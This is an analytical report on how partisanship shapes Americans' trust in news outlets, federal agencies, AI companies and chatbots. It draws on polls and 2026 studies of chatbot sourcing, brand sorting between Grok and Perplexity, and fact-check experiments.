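If NewsGuard asked each chatbot the same number of questions, each percentage is based on 24 answers and has a margin of error of about 20 points. The difference between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the smaller differences may be due to chance. NewsGuard chose questions related to the sites, so the results do not show how often chatbots cite those sites in ordinary use. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

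Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period. A chatbot that ignored politics when choosing pages would therefore still cite them more often, though conservatives could take the difference as evidence of bias.

Other investigations found similar sites just before the November 2026 election. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reports that NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat, Sean McCann, at the top of its answer and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a site whose 16 articles were all about him. The *Beacon* was one of ten such sites, each promoting a single Democrat. NPR could not find out who ran them, and the House Democrats' campaign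 committee denied involvement. Huo notes that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so the problem is not inevitable.

Democrats have a similar reason for suspicion. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses the Ballot Brief, an AI-written election site that one man controls. In tests by the *Washington Post*, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of election answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first relied on nonprofit voter guides but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

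Search engines also return poor sources. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search engines when asked about false foreign narratives, and that AI answers for the most part cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results did. But a search engine lets people choose from a list of links, while a chatbot combines its sources into one answer. In 7.7% of the answers in NewsGuard's audit, the only source the chatbot named in the text was a partisan site.

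Research on chatbots' use of sources does not always separate slant from other faults. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that 90% of their election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure combines all three faults, so it does not show how many answers favored one party.

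So far there is little sign that the party gap in trust in news extends to AI. Pew found almost no difference between Republicans' and Democrats' trust in AI search summaries. If people judged the summaries mainly by the news outlets behind them, Republicans should have trusted them much less. People may not look at the links, in which case publicizing chatbots' sources could lower trust even if the answers stayed the same.

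## Rival news outlets and rival chatbots

In 1972, an American who disliked one network's evening news could switch to another, but the programs were much alike. Cable television and the web later offered news with a political point of view. In 1987, the Federal Communications Commission, with help from President Reagan, repealed the Fairness Doctrine, a rule that had required broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, part of the commission's reasoning was that new technology had already given Americans plenty of sources. Fox News began broadcasting in 1996, and openly partisan websites followed.

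Choice and distrust may reinforce each other. Suppose a Republican who finds a network unfair switches to a conservative channel. Hosts there often criticize the network he left, so he trusts it less and has little reason to go back. As viewers like him leave, the network's audience becomes more Democratic, and it loses less business by annoying Republicans.

Andrew Guess and three colleagues tested part of this cycle during the 2018 midterm campaign, in a study published in 2021. They offered money to members of a 1,037-person online panel to change their browser settings and the accounts they followed on social media, so that some would see more of Fox News and others more of HuffPost, a left-leaning site. The change in reading habits lasted at least eight weeks. It had little direct effect on people's political opinions, but as much as a year later, both groups seemed to trust the mainstream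 media less.

Left-leaning and right-leaning news both had this effect, so partisan outlets could create a party gap if Republicans relied on them more than Democrats did, but not if both parties relied on them equally.

### Trust in individual outlets

In May 2026, YouGov asked 2,102 adult citizens about 48 news outlets. The table shows the outlets with the largest reported differences in net trust between Democrats and Republicans. A minus sign means Republicans trusted the outlet more.

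| Outlet | Democrats' net trust minus Republicans' |
|---|---|
| CNN | 85 points |
| PBS | 78 points |
| *New York Times* | 73 points |
| NBC | 70 points |
| NPR | 70 points |
| One America News | −33 points |
| Newsmax | −41 points |
| Fox Business Channel | −65 points |
| Fox News | −85 points |

These differences look larger than the party gaps in Gallup's and Pew's polls partly because net trust also counts distrust. A drop in the share of people who trust an outlet usually comes with a rise in the share who distrust it, so differences in net trust tend to be about twice as large as differences in the share who trust. The 85-point difference for CNN is therefore equivalent to a party gap of roughly 40 to 45 points in the share who trust it, which is still well above the 23 points Pew found in September 2026 for national news organizations in general.

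Democrats were more likely to trust than distrust 42 of the 48 outlets, compared with only 15 for Republicans. Both parties trusted 10 outlets on balance, while only Democrats trusted another 32 and only Republicans trusted another 5. In both parties, more people distrusted than trusted the remaining outlet, the conservative website the Daily Caller.

When pollsters ask a general question about "the news media," most of the outlets that come to mind are ones that Democrats trust and Republicans do not. The answers therefore show a large gap between the parties, even though Republicans also have outlets they trust.

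Republicans also concentrate on one outlet. Fifty-eight percent had gotten news from Fox News in the past month, and fewer than 25% had used any other single outlet. A 2025 Pew study of 30 news sources found that almost the same share, 57%, regularly got news from Fox. Democrats used a wider range of outlets. Just under half had used CNN, and at least a third had used each of ABC, NBC, CBS and the *New York Times*. If partisan outlets lower trust in other news, as the 2018 experiment suggests, they would lower it more among Republicans because of this difference in habits.

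Many of the ten outlets with positive net trust among members of both parties specialize in something other than politics. They include The Weather Channel, *Forbes*, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Financial Times*, *Business Insider* and the *Economist*. Readers who want a forecast or a stock price can check later whether it was right, and they have less reason to care about the outlet's politics.

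### How a general question can hide brand sorting

Suppose 60% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans trust chatbot A, while 20% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans trust chatbot B. A pollster asks people whether they trust "AI chatbots", and each person answers about whichever of the two comes to mind.

| What the pollster asks about | Democrats who trust it | Republicans who trust it | Party gap |
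|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Chatbot B | 20% | 60% | −40 points |
| "AI chatbots", if A and B come to mind equally often | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| "AI chatbots", if A comes to mind four times as often as B | 52% | 28% | 24 points |

In the third row, answers to the general question show no party gap, although each brand has a 40-point gap. In the last row, brand A is much better known, and more than half of its party gap shows up in answers to the general question.

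Something like the third row has happened with social media. In September 2026, Pew found that Republicans and Democrats differed by only 3 points in their trust in information from social media sites. But in YouGov's poll, Donald Trump's platform, Truth Social, had net trust of +12 among Republicans and −46 among Democrats. Republicans also trusted X more than Democrats did, while Democrats trusted the other platforms more, especially Bluesky, Reddit and TikTok.

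Chatbots are closer to the last row, because people use one brand far more than the others. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) gives the share of adults who ever use each chatbot.

| Chatbot | Adults who use it, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% |
| Gemini | 24% |
| Copilot | 17% |
| Meta AI | 14% |
| Grok | 8% |
| Claude | 6% |
| Character.ai | 3% |

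Democrats and Republicans differ only slightly in their answers to general questions about AI, which suggests that the most popular products are not yet strongly partisan. If the parties disagreed sharply about ChatGPT, those answers would probably differ more. The answers are weak evidence about Grok or Claude, which have too few users to affect the overall results much.

Naming brands also changes how many people report using chatbots for news. In YouGov's poll, 6% of Americans said they had gotten news from "AI chatbots" in the past month, but 10% said they had gotten it from ChatGPT.

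### ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok by party

The available figures show little party difference in who uses ChatGPT. In a late 2025 survey by the market research firm EMI Research Solutions (2025), 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had used it in the past 30 days. Gemini was also popular with Republicans, at 43%. EMI buys its respondents from several online panels, and ChatGPT use ranged from 36% to 71% across panels, so the 5-point party difference means little. In a separate EMI survey, 43% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans were familiar with ChatGPT.

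Party differences among Grok and Claude users are harder to measure. A typical poll of 1,000 adults would include about 80 Grok users, so its estimate of the Republican share of them would have a margin of error of about 11 points. For Claude, with about 60 users, the margin would be 13 points.

Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's score in an annual Harris poll of company reputations was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by 2026. The gap for Anthropic, which makes Claude, was 1 point. John Gerzema, the chief executive of The Harris Poll, said that all the AI firms in the poll except Anthropic had shifted to the right.

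Anthropic's small gap is surprising because Trump had attacked the company. In late February 2026, he called it a "Radical Left AI company", and it lost its Pentagon contract for refusing to loosen safeguards on military use of Claude. The next day, Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). In Epoch AI's surveys (2026), the share of adults using Claude each week was 3.0% in early March and 4.3% a month later, though Epoch AI found only modest statistical evidence of an upward trend.

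OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to work with the Pentagon. Euronews (2026) reported that QuitGPT, the campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions, urged people to switch to alternatives including Claude and Gemini and strongly advised against Grok. Recommending a rival may make a boycott more effective, as it did in Archer's experiments on Trump's attacks on Fox News.

If Democrats had rallied to Claude while Republicans turned against it, Anthropic's reputation should have split by party. The Harris interviews showed no such split, though many of them may have taken place before people heard about the dispute. Many people may also not have known the company. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll · May 2026* (2026) asked people to describe their views in their own words, and most did not know enough about AI companies to tell them apart. Slingshot Strategies also found that supporters of both parties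 praised Anthropic's refusal to help with domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so some Republicans may have liked the company's position even though their president did not.

### Chatbots sold to conservatives

A few companies have built chatbots for people who think the main ones are too liberal. In late 2025, Brookings gave two political quizzes to Arya, the chatbot from the social media site Gab, and to Truth Search, the one on Truth Social.

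Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question. It rated Democrats 20 and Republicans 70 on a scale of 0 to 100, while nearly every other chatbot rated the parties equally or did not answer. Arya was also unreliable. When Brookings asked each question three times, its answers differed on 42.5% of the questions. It sometimes scrambled the answer choices, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly".

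The quizzes seem to contradict the *Washington Post* test, in which Arya usually gave left-leaning arguments. But the *Post* asked for short answers in the model's own words, while on the quizzes it had to pick from a list, and Gab may have changed the model between the tests. A company may find it easier to change which option a chatbot picks than which arguments it produces. The Decoder suggests that Grok still leans left on many questions because xAI trained it on the same data as its rivals, or even on their outputs.

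Truth Search runs on technology from Perplexity, an AI search company, and was conservative mainly in its choice of sources. It cited the same few outlets for every question, even when their articles had little to do with the subject. For example, it cited an article on Trump at the United Nations in response to a question about public broadcasting. Its answers still placed it on the left in both quizzes.

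A conservative who chooses one of these products for its label may therefore get answers much like those he wanted to avoid. He might not notice if he judges a chatbot by its brand or links. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, may not match its label either. xAI promotes it as more neutral than Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four AI models rate articles about 1,394 politicians, and all four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased.

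So far, no conservative chatbot has an audience as large as Fox News's. Thirty-six percent of Americans got news from Fox in a single month, while only 8% use Grok for any purpose.

### Who asks Grok and who asks Perplexity

The clearest evidence that Republicans and Democrats favor different chatbots comes from X, where people can tag Grok or Perplexity in a reply and ask whether a post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analyzed all 1,671,841 such English-language requests made between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

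Both chatbots were available on X, so even if Republicans are more active there in general, that cannot explain the difference. Both chatbots were also more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate than posts from Democratic-leaning ones, so Republicans' preference for Grok was not due to it always taking their side.

The choice of chatbot often affected the answer. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a claim true and the other false. Neither was clearly more reliable. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

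The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the chatbots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew a check came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity. Grok's name therefore seems to carry a political meaning that Perplexity's does not, at least for Americans shown fact-checks in a survey.

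People who ask for fact-checks on X are unusual among chatbot users because they are often arguing about politics in front of an audience, and may want support for their side as much as an answer. Fact-checks made up only 7.6% of requests to the two chatbots on X, so people may be less likely to choose a chatbot along party lines for the other 92.4%.

### Fact-checks from matched and opposed chatbots

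Two experiments from 2026 tested whether people believe a chatbot more when its political leaning matches theirs. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker from the same model, GPT-5.1. They limited each to news outlets on one side and instructed it to reflect that side's principles. Both also had to cite a fact-checking source, such as Snopes, when possible.

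In the first experiment, 412 people rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale. Half the headlines were true, and the researchers balanced them between the parties. Each person then discussed four headlines with one chatbot and four with the other, and rated each headline again. In the second experiment, 293 people chose one of the chatbots and discussed all eight headlines with it. The researchers didn't tell participants which way the chatbots leaned, but showed them examples of the outlets each one used, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Newsmax for the other.

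| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, both chatbots | Change in trust, chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, chatbot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, chatbot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbots changed people's trust whether or not their political leanings matched. This happened even when the chatbots were wrong, so a popular chatbot with a bad source list could mislead people in both parties.

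A chatbot's politics mattered only for true headlines that were distant from a person's own views, such as good news for the other party. The researchers measured political distance on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, each additional point of distance between a person and the chatbot changed the effect on trust by about 0.099 − 0.051*h*, where *h* is the distance between the person and the headline. For a headline four points away, this equals −0.105, so a chatbot three points further from the person's politics would raise trust by about 0.3 points less, roughly a third of the average gain. The researchers found no such pattern for false headlines.

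People nevertheless preferred a chatbot on their own side. In the second experiment, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Most moderates (75.4%) chose the left-leaning one. The example outlets may partly explain why conservatives chose the opposing chatbot more often than liberals did. The right-leaning chatbot's list included Breitbart, which has the lowest net trust of any outlet in YouGov's poll, and the Daily Caller, which more Republicans distrust than trust.

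These results suggest that accurate information could still reach people even if brand sorting became widespread. But the experiment made that outcome more likely. Both chatbots gave the right verdict at least 80% of the time, so they must usually have agreed. People also had to talk to the chatbot before rating a headline again, whereas outside the experiment they can ignore an unwelcome answer or never ask. Neither chatbot had a famous name or owner. Grok has both, and its name did divide people by party, so a brand's reputation may matter more than the slant of its answers.

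### What may limit sorting

Few companies can afford to build a leading model, and the largest companies need customers in both parties. A company with 44% of adults as users has more to lose by offending half the country than a cable channel with a small, loyal audience. But a partisan chatbot can run on another company's model. Truth Social used Perplexity's technology, and He and colleagues made two opposing fact-checkers out of one OpenAI model with a list of websites and a set of instructions. The web searches cost about 48 cents per participant. A shortage of customers is therefore a bigger obstacle to partisan chatbots than the cost of making them.

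Most people also choose a chatbot for reasons unrelated to politics. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work, while 13% of all adults use them for news. Someone who likes how ChatGPT handles spreadsheets, or whose employer pays for Copilot, may ask the same chatbot about a Senate race. Many of the outlets that both parties trust are known for weather or business news, which suggests that being useful outside politics can protect a brand's reputation.

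Party differences in AI use at work also seem to have little to do with politics. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025, but the difference disappeared after they accounted for education, industry and occupation.

Even people who discuss politics with a chatbot may not need a partisan one. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that Americans who discuss politics with Claude get information rather than recommendations. A voter doesn't need a chatbot that shares his views to find out when the polls close.

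A chatbot that adjusts its answers to each user could serve supporters of both parties under one name, which a television channel cannot do. In tests by Törnberg and Schimmel, a one-line introduction from a conservative Republican shifted the models' answers about eight times as far as one from a progressive Democrat. Across the six models, those that leaned further left by default also tended to move further right for the conservative (correlation 0.80). A Republican who tells ChatGPT his politics may therefore have little reason to switch to Grok.

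If chatbots adapted their answers to each user's politics, Democrats and Republicans would be less likely to favor different chatbots, but they could still come to believe different things. A Democrat and a Republican might both trust ChatGPT and get different answers to the same question about immigration. A poll measuring trust in each chatbot by name would show no party gap.

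## Who owns the source and which party governs

People may trust a source more when their own side controls it. A Republican who doubted a federal agency's figures under a Democratic president might accept new figures from the same agency under a Republican one. The politics of a newspaper, network or chatbot's owner could affect trust in a similar way.

Who controls a source could affect trust in it for several reasons. People may expect officials or owners who share their values to be more honest. Party leaders have less reason to attack an agency they run, so their supporters may hear fewer complaints about it. Some people may answer a poll to show support for their side rather than to report how much they trust the source. A new president or owner may also change the information itself, in which case a change in trust could be a sensible response to what people read.

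### Trust in federal agencies changed sides

In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 72% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans had at least a moderate amount of trust in federal agencies for information about the government. By the summer of 2026, with Trump back in office, 41% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans did (AP-NORC, 2026). The 2020 figures in the table come from AP-NORC's slides.

| Year | President | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
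|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Trump | 56% | 48% | 8 |
| 2024 | Biden | 72% | 26% | 46 |
| 2026 | Trump | 41% | 49% | −8 |

The margin of error for each party in 2026 was about 6 points, so both parties' changes since 2024 are too large to be due to chance, but the 8-point gaps in 2020 and 2026 could be.

The share of Republicans with high trust (a great deal or quite a bit) barely changed, from 8% in 2024 to 9% in 2026, while the share with a moderate amount rose from 18% to 40%. (One of AP-NORC's summary slides mistakenly describes the combined 49% as having high trust.) Among Democrats, high trust fell from 30% to 12%. Among all adults it fell from 18% to 11%, the largest drop for any of the 15 sources in the poll, according to USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem* (2026).

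In 2026, 55% of Republicans thought the president's political beliefs had a great deal or quite a bit of influence over federal information, up from 45% in 2024. Among Democrats, the share rose from 56% to 63%. These increases are close to the margin of error, but there is no sign that either party saw less influence than before. Republicans still came to trust the agencies more, perhaps because they minded the president's influence less when they agreed with him.

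Changes at the agencies may also be one reason Democrats trusted them less in 2026 than in 2020, even though Trump was president both times. *Six in 10 Americans don’t trust what the federal government tells them* (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026) reports that thousands of federal employees have left or lost their jobs since Trump returned to office, and that experts have warned of risks to the quality of government data.

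But a large part of the change in trust in government came before the new administration had time to do much. Pew Research Center's *Trust in government by party and ideology* gives the share of people who trust the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time. Among conservative Republicans, it rose from 7% in May 2024 to 19% in February 2025, weeks after the inauguration, and to 26% that September. Among liberal Democrats, it fell from 33% to 14% and then to 5%. About two-thirds of each change had happened by February.

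People changing parties cannot explain all of this. *Trump's 2024 victory flipped the psychological differences between liberals and conservatives* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed American voters for 20 weeks and found that Democrats' trust in institutions fell after Trump won.

The pattern also long predates Trump. Using surveys from five decades, Morisi, Jost and Singh found that conservatives' trust in government depended more on who was president than liberals' did. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, conservatives trusted the government 7 points more when the president shared their ideology, while liberals trusted it only 1 point more. In the General Social Survey, the increases were 16 points for conservatives and 10 for liberals, according to LSE's *Republicans trust the government more than Democrats do under their own presidents*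 (2019).

Recent polls differ on which party's trust changes more when the governing party changes. Partnership for Public Service's *The State of Public Trust in Government 2025* (2025) reports that, over one year, trust in the federal government rose from 10% to 42% among Republicans and fell from 39% to 31% among Democrats. In AP-NORC's polls on federal agencies, trust fell more among Democrats than it rose among Republicans.

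### Where control of the White House matters less

Vaccination is an exception. Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders report that in AP-NORC's 2026 poll, about six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents alike had little or no trust in what the federal government told them about it. On crime, 60% of Democrats but only 32% of Republicans had little or no trust. The administration had changed long-standing vaccine recommendations, which gave Democrats a new reason for doubt. Many Republicans may have kept doubts they already had.

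Republicans also remained suspicious of election results. Only 29% had high trust in government certifications of results in 2026, slightly more than in 2024, even though their party held the presidency. Trump had spent months repeating false claims of mass fraud in the 2020 election, which may have influenced his supporters more than his being in office did. Also, state and local officials do most of the certifying, not the president. Among Democrats, high trust fell from 65% to 44%.

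The wording of poll questions matters here as well. In March 2026, the polling firm SSRS (2026) found that 53% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats tended to trust federal statistics, a difference well within the margin of error. In the same poll, 69% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans had very little or no confidence in the federal government. Many Democrats who distrusted the government still trusted its statistics in general, perhaps because a question about statistics makes them think of career staff rather than the president.

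Democrats were more suspicious of particular numbers. In an early 2026 survey (YouGov, 2026), 62% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans thought the government underestimated unemployment, and 59% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans thought it underestimated inflation. Low figures for either would make a president look good, so Democrats may have suspected Trump of lowering them. But Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to think the government underestimated ocean temperatures and COVID-19 deaths, subjects on which the parties disagreed long before his second term. Their answers may partly reflect how serious they think each problem is.

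### Why Republican trust in news recovered

Presidents do not run CNN or the *New York Times*, so there is less reason to expect trust in news to depend on who governs. Supporters of the president may even have reason to trust the press less, because reporters spend much of their time scrutinizing the people in power.

The best evidence that Trump's return to the White House made a difference comes from early 2025. Pew Research Center's *Republicans have become more likely since 2024 to trust information* (2025) notes that a rise in Republicans' trust coincided with his return. But Pew's Elisa Shearer said it was hard to tell how much of the rise was due to the new administration, according to Coast 93.1's *Study finds little agreement between Republicans and Democrats on media sources*.

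Republicans became more trusting of all three kinds of source that Pew Research Center asks about, and then less trusting of all three.

| Republicans with at least some trust | September 2024 | March 2025 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National news organizations | 40% | 53% | 44% | 50% |
| Local news organizations | 66% | 75% | 64% | 69% |
| Social media sites | 37% | 45% | 37% | 37% |

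A new editor or owner at one network could not have caused this rise in Republicans' trust. A change in the survey might have, but it would probably have affected Democrats too, and their trust in each source moved by no more than 4 points between September 2024 and March 2025. Republicans' good mood after the election seems a more likely cause. If so, most of that good mood was gone by September 2025.

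Gallup's data are harder to fit with the idea that Republicans trust the news when they govern. Republican trust stayed at or below 21% throughout Trump's first term. In 2025, Republicans' trust in the executive branch rose by 83 points, yet their trust in the mass media was 8%, the lowest Gallup has recorded. Democrats' trust in the media rose after Trump took office in 2017, the opposite of what the idea predicts.

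The rise between 2025 and 2026 needs another explanation, because Trump was president for the whole period. Pew found that trust in national news rose by 6 points among Republicans, by 4 among Democrats, and in most age groups, so something that affected both parties may have been partly responsible. In Gallup's polls, however, trust rose only among Republicans and independents. The 8% Gallup found among Republicans in 2025 may also have been too low by chance.

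Republicans' opinions of particular outlets do not seem to have improved. In May 2026, YouGov found that their average net trust had fallen by 5 points in a year, with some of the largest drops for CNN, the *Los Angeles Times* and the BBC. In SSRS's March poll, 60% of Republicans had very little or no confidence in the mass media. Trust may not have risen until the summer, or Republicans may have softened toward "the media" in general without changing their minds about the outlets they dislike.

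Republicans had begun to think better of the news, but a fight between Trump and the press has given them a reason to take sides again, which could reverse the gains. After Gallup's September poll, the White House banned several outlets. Fischer reports that CNN, MS NOW and Politico sued the administration and asked the judge to stop Trump from reviving the ban.

### CBS after its new owner changed the leadership

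In October 2025, Paramount Skydance, which owns CBS, made Bari Weiss editor in chief of CBS News. Paramount also bought The Free Press, the digital outlet Weiss had founded, for $150 million. She had resigned from the *New York Times* in 2020, criticizing a culture she said was closed to certain viewpoints, according to Pew Research Center's *Bari Weiss named editor-in-chief at CBS News*.

By the following May, Democrats' net trust in CBS had fallen by 32 points in a year, equivalent to a drop of roughly 16 points in the share of Democrats who trust it. This was the largest decline for any outlet in YouGov's poll, and Democrats' net trust in all outlets fell by an average of 6 points. The next largest decline, 24 points, was for MS NOW, which had recently changed its name from MSNBC and which many people no longer recognized.

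NewscastStudio's *Local news outperforms network brands’ trust levels* (2026) gives combined figures for viewers of both parties. Trust in CBS fell from 48% to 38% in a year, and the trade publication suggests that the changes in management and reports of leaders interfering in coverage may partly explain the drop. But trust in Fox News, which was not involved in the merger, also fell by 10 points, from 43% to 33%.

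CBS did not clearly gain trust among Republicans as it lost trust among Democrats. Its net trust among all Americans fell by 12 points in YouGov's poll. Democrats were about 31% of the sample, so their 32-point decline accounts for about 10 of those points. To account for the other 2, net trust among everyone else must have fallen by about 3 points on average. Republicans' net trust could have risen only if independents' net trust fell.

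One reason may be that regular viewers notice changes first, and more Democrats than Republicans get news from CBS. Republicans who stopped watching years ago may not know or care who runs the network now.

The changes at CBS are therefore a poor explanation for the recovery in Republicans' trust in news. The largest rise in Pew's figures also came before Weiss's appointment. CBS may instead have helped narrow the party gap by giving Democrats a reason to trust a major network less.

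### Twitter before and after Elon Musk

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. By 2026, Republicans trusted it far more than Democrats did, and among social media platforms only Truth Social divided the parties as much. In YouGov's poll, X's net trust among all Americans was −21.

That poll does not show how the parties felt about Twitter under its old owners, but Pew's figures for social media sites in general cover the years before and after the sale. Between August 2022 and September 2024, Republicans' trust in these sites rose from 27% to 37%, while Democrats' trust stayed at 38%. The timing fits the idea that conservatives felt more welcome on a platform Musk controlled. But Republican trust had already risen 8 points between June 2021 and August 2022, and the question also covers Facebook, YouTube and every other site.

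Musk's ownership of X cannot explain all of the change in its reputation. Axios reports that the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of X in the annual Harris poll of company reputations has widened since 2024, two years after Musk bought it. The gap is also widening for Nvidia, Meta and TikTok, which suggests that people have changed their views of large technology companies generally, not only of Musk's.

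### AI companies and regulation of AI

Republicans increasingly view AI companies more favorably than Democrats do, while Democrats still trust the news more. In the Harris poll, Republicans' rating of OpenAI was 1 point higher than Democrats' in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. In the 2026 poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring people in his party.

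Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a similar change in the share of people in each party, including leaners, who had little or no confidence in AI companies or in the government's regulation of AI.

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 60% | 65% | 53% |
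| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 70% | 74% | 61% |

Doubt about the companies was 59% among all adults in both years because shifts in opposite directions offset each other. Doubt about regulation changed more, as one would expect if answers partly reflect opinions of the government. In 2024, under a Democratic president, most Republicans doubted that the government could regulate AI. Two years later, a larger majority of Democrats doubted it.

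The next table compares these changes with changes in trust in information. For the two AI questions, the gap is the difference in the share of people who did not express doubt.

| What people rated | Poll | Party gap, 2024 | Party gap, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information from federal agencies | AP-NORC | 46 | −8 | −54 |
| Government regulation of AI | Pew Research Center | 16 | −13 | −29 |
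| National news organizations | Pew Research Center | 38 | 23 | −15 |
| AI companies | Pew Research Center | 1 | −12 | −13 |
| Local news organizations | Pew Research Center | 17 | 12 | −5 |
| Social media sites | Pew Research Center | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The questions and answer scales differ, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, the gap changed most for the two things the federal government runs, and much less for private companies. The president's party probably affects trust in private companies much less than trust in federal agencies, if at all.

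### Why a company's reputation says little about trust in its chatbot

A person can dislike OpenAI for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT's accuracy, such as expecting AI to harm their career and wages. In the Harris poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected this harm.

In a February 2026 survey, Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to doubt AI companies, but members of both parties used chatbots at almost the same rate. This is some evidence that people separate their views of AI companies from their views of the chatbots, although use does not prove trust. USAFacts reports that only about 14% of people who use AI trust the information they get from it.

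DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment tested the connection more directly. Telling people about Sam Altman's ties to the other party added little to the effect of warning them about slanted training data, so they seem to have cared more about bias in the answers than about Altman's politics.

An owner's politics might matter more if people thought the owner was changing a chatbot's answers. At CBS, a new owner appointed a new editor, and viewers heard reports that managers were interfering in coverage. If a chatbot's answers on immigration shifted soon after its chief executive met the president, Democrats might react as they did to CBS. Polls have so far found that the two parties trust AI answers equally or that Republicans trust them slightly more, so there is no sign yet that Democrats' growing dislike of AI companies has had much effect on their trust in the answers.

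### Did Trump's dispute with Anthropic divide opinion of the company?

If people judge companies by their relations with the president, Trump's dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of Claude should have made Democrats like the company more and Republicans like it less.

In the 2026 Harris poll, Anthropic's scores among Democrats and Republicans differed by only 1 point. The company ranked 15th of 100 well-known brands (OpenAI ranked 68th), so both parties must have rated it fairly well. Axios gives no earlier score for Anthropic, so the poll does not show whether the dispute changed its ratings.

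A small party difference could hide a large effect. Suppose Anthropic would have followed OpenAI and become 12 points more popular among Republicans than among Democrats. If a dispute then cut that gap by 11 points, the remaining 1-point difference would look like no reaction. But Anthropic might not have followed OpenAI anyway, since it was less well known and fewer people had an opinion of it to change. Its small difference may also have little to do with Trump, because the companies in the poll with ties to AI generally had better reputations when their party differences were smaller.

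### What the next elections could test

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and will take control in January 2027, while Trump remains president. If trust in federal agencies depends on the presidency, Democrats' trust should stay low, because Trump will still choose the agencies' leaders. Trust in Congress should change sooner. Gallup found in 2025 that Democrats' trust in both the legislative and executive branches had fallen significantly.

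Confidence in the regulation of AI could rise or fall, since Pew asks about "the U.S. government", which includes both Congress and the president. A new AI law might reassure some Democrats, but if they became more confident before Congress passed one, party control would be a better explanation.

Before the midterms, 44% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans had high trust in government certifications of election results. State and local officials certified the results under much the same procedures whichever party won. If trust rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans after the vote, that would suggest people partly judge the process by who wins.

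If Republicans' trust in federal agencies falls in 2027, pollsters will need to allow for the possibility that the cause is disappointment with Trump rather than the new Congress. By April 2026, 54% of Republicans thought the government was operating better than a year earlier and 28% thought it was operating worse, according to Partnership for Public Service (2026). That result was less favorable than the year before.

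A Democratic president in 2029 would provide a stronger test. Trust in federal agencies and in the regulation of AI should then swing back toward Democrats. OpenAI's advantage among Republicans should shrink if it comes from the company's association with Trump's government, but not if Democrats are mainly worried about jobs. Company executives could complicate the result by courting the new president.

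A change of president might not affect trust in chatbots' answers. If it reversed Democrats' and Republicans' views of federal agencies, but the two parties trusted ChatGPT equally both before and after, then party control would not have affected trust in ChatGPT's answers. To find out, pollsters would need to ask before January 2029 how much people trust answers from named chatbots, and repeat the questions afterward.

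## Measures meant to win trust from both parties

To win trust from both parties, a measure has to raise one party's trust without lowering the other's. Making a chatbot more conservative, for example, might lead Republicans to trust it more and Democrats to trust it less, which would reverse the party gap instead of closing it.

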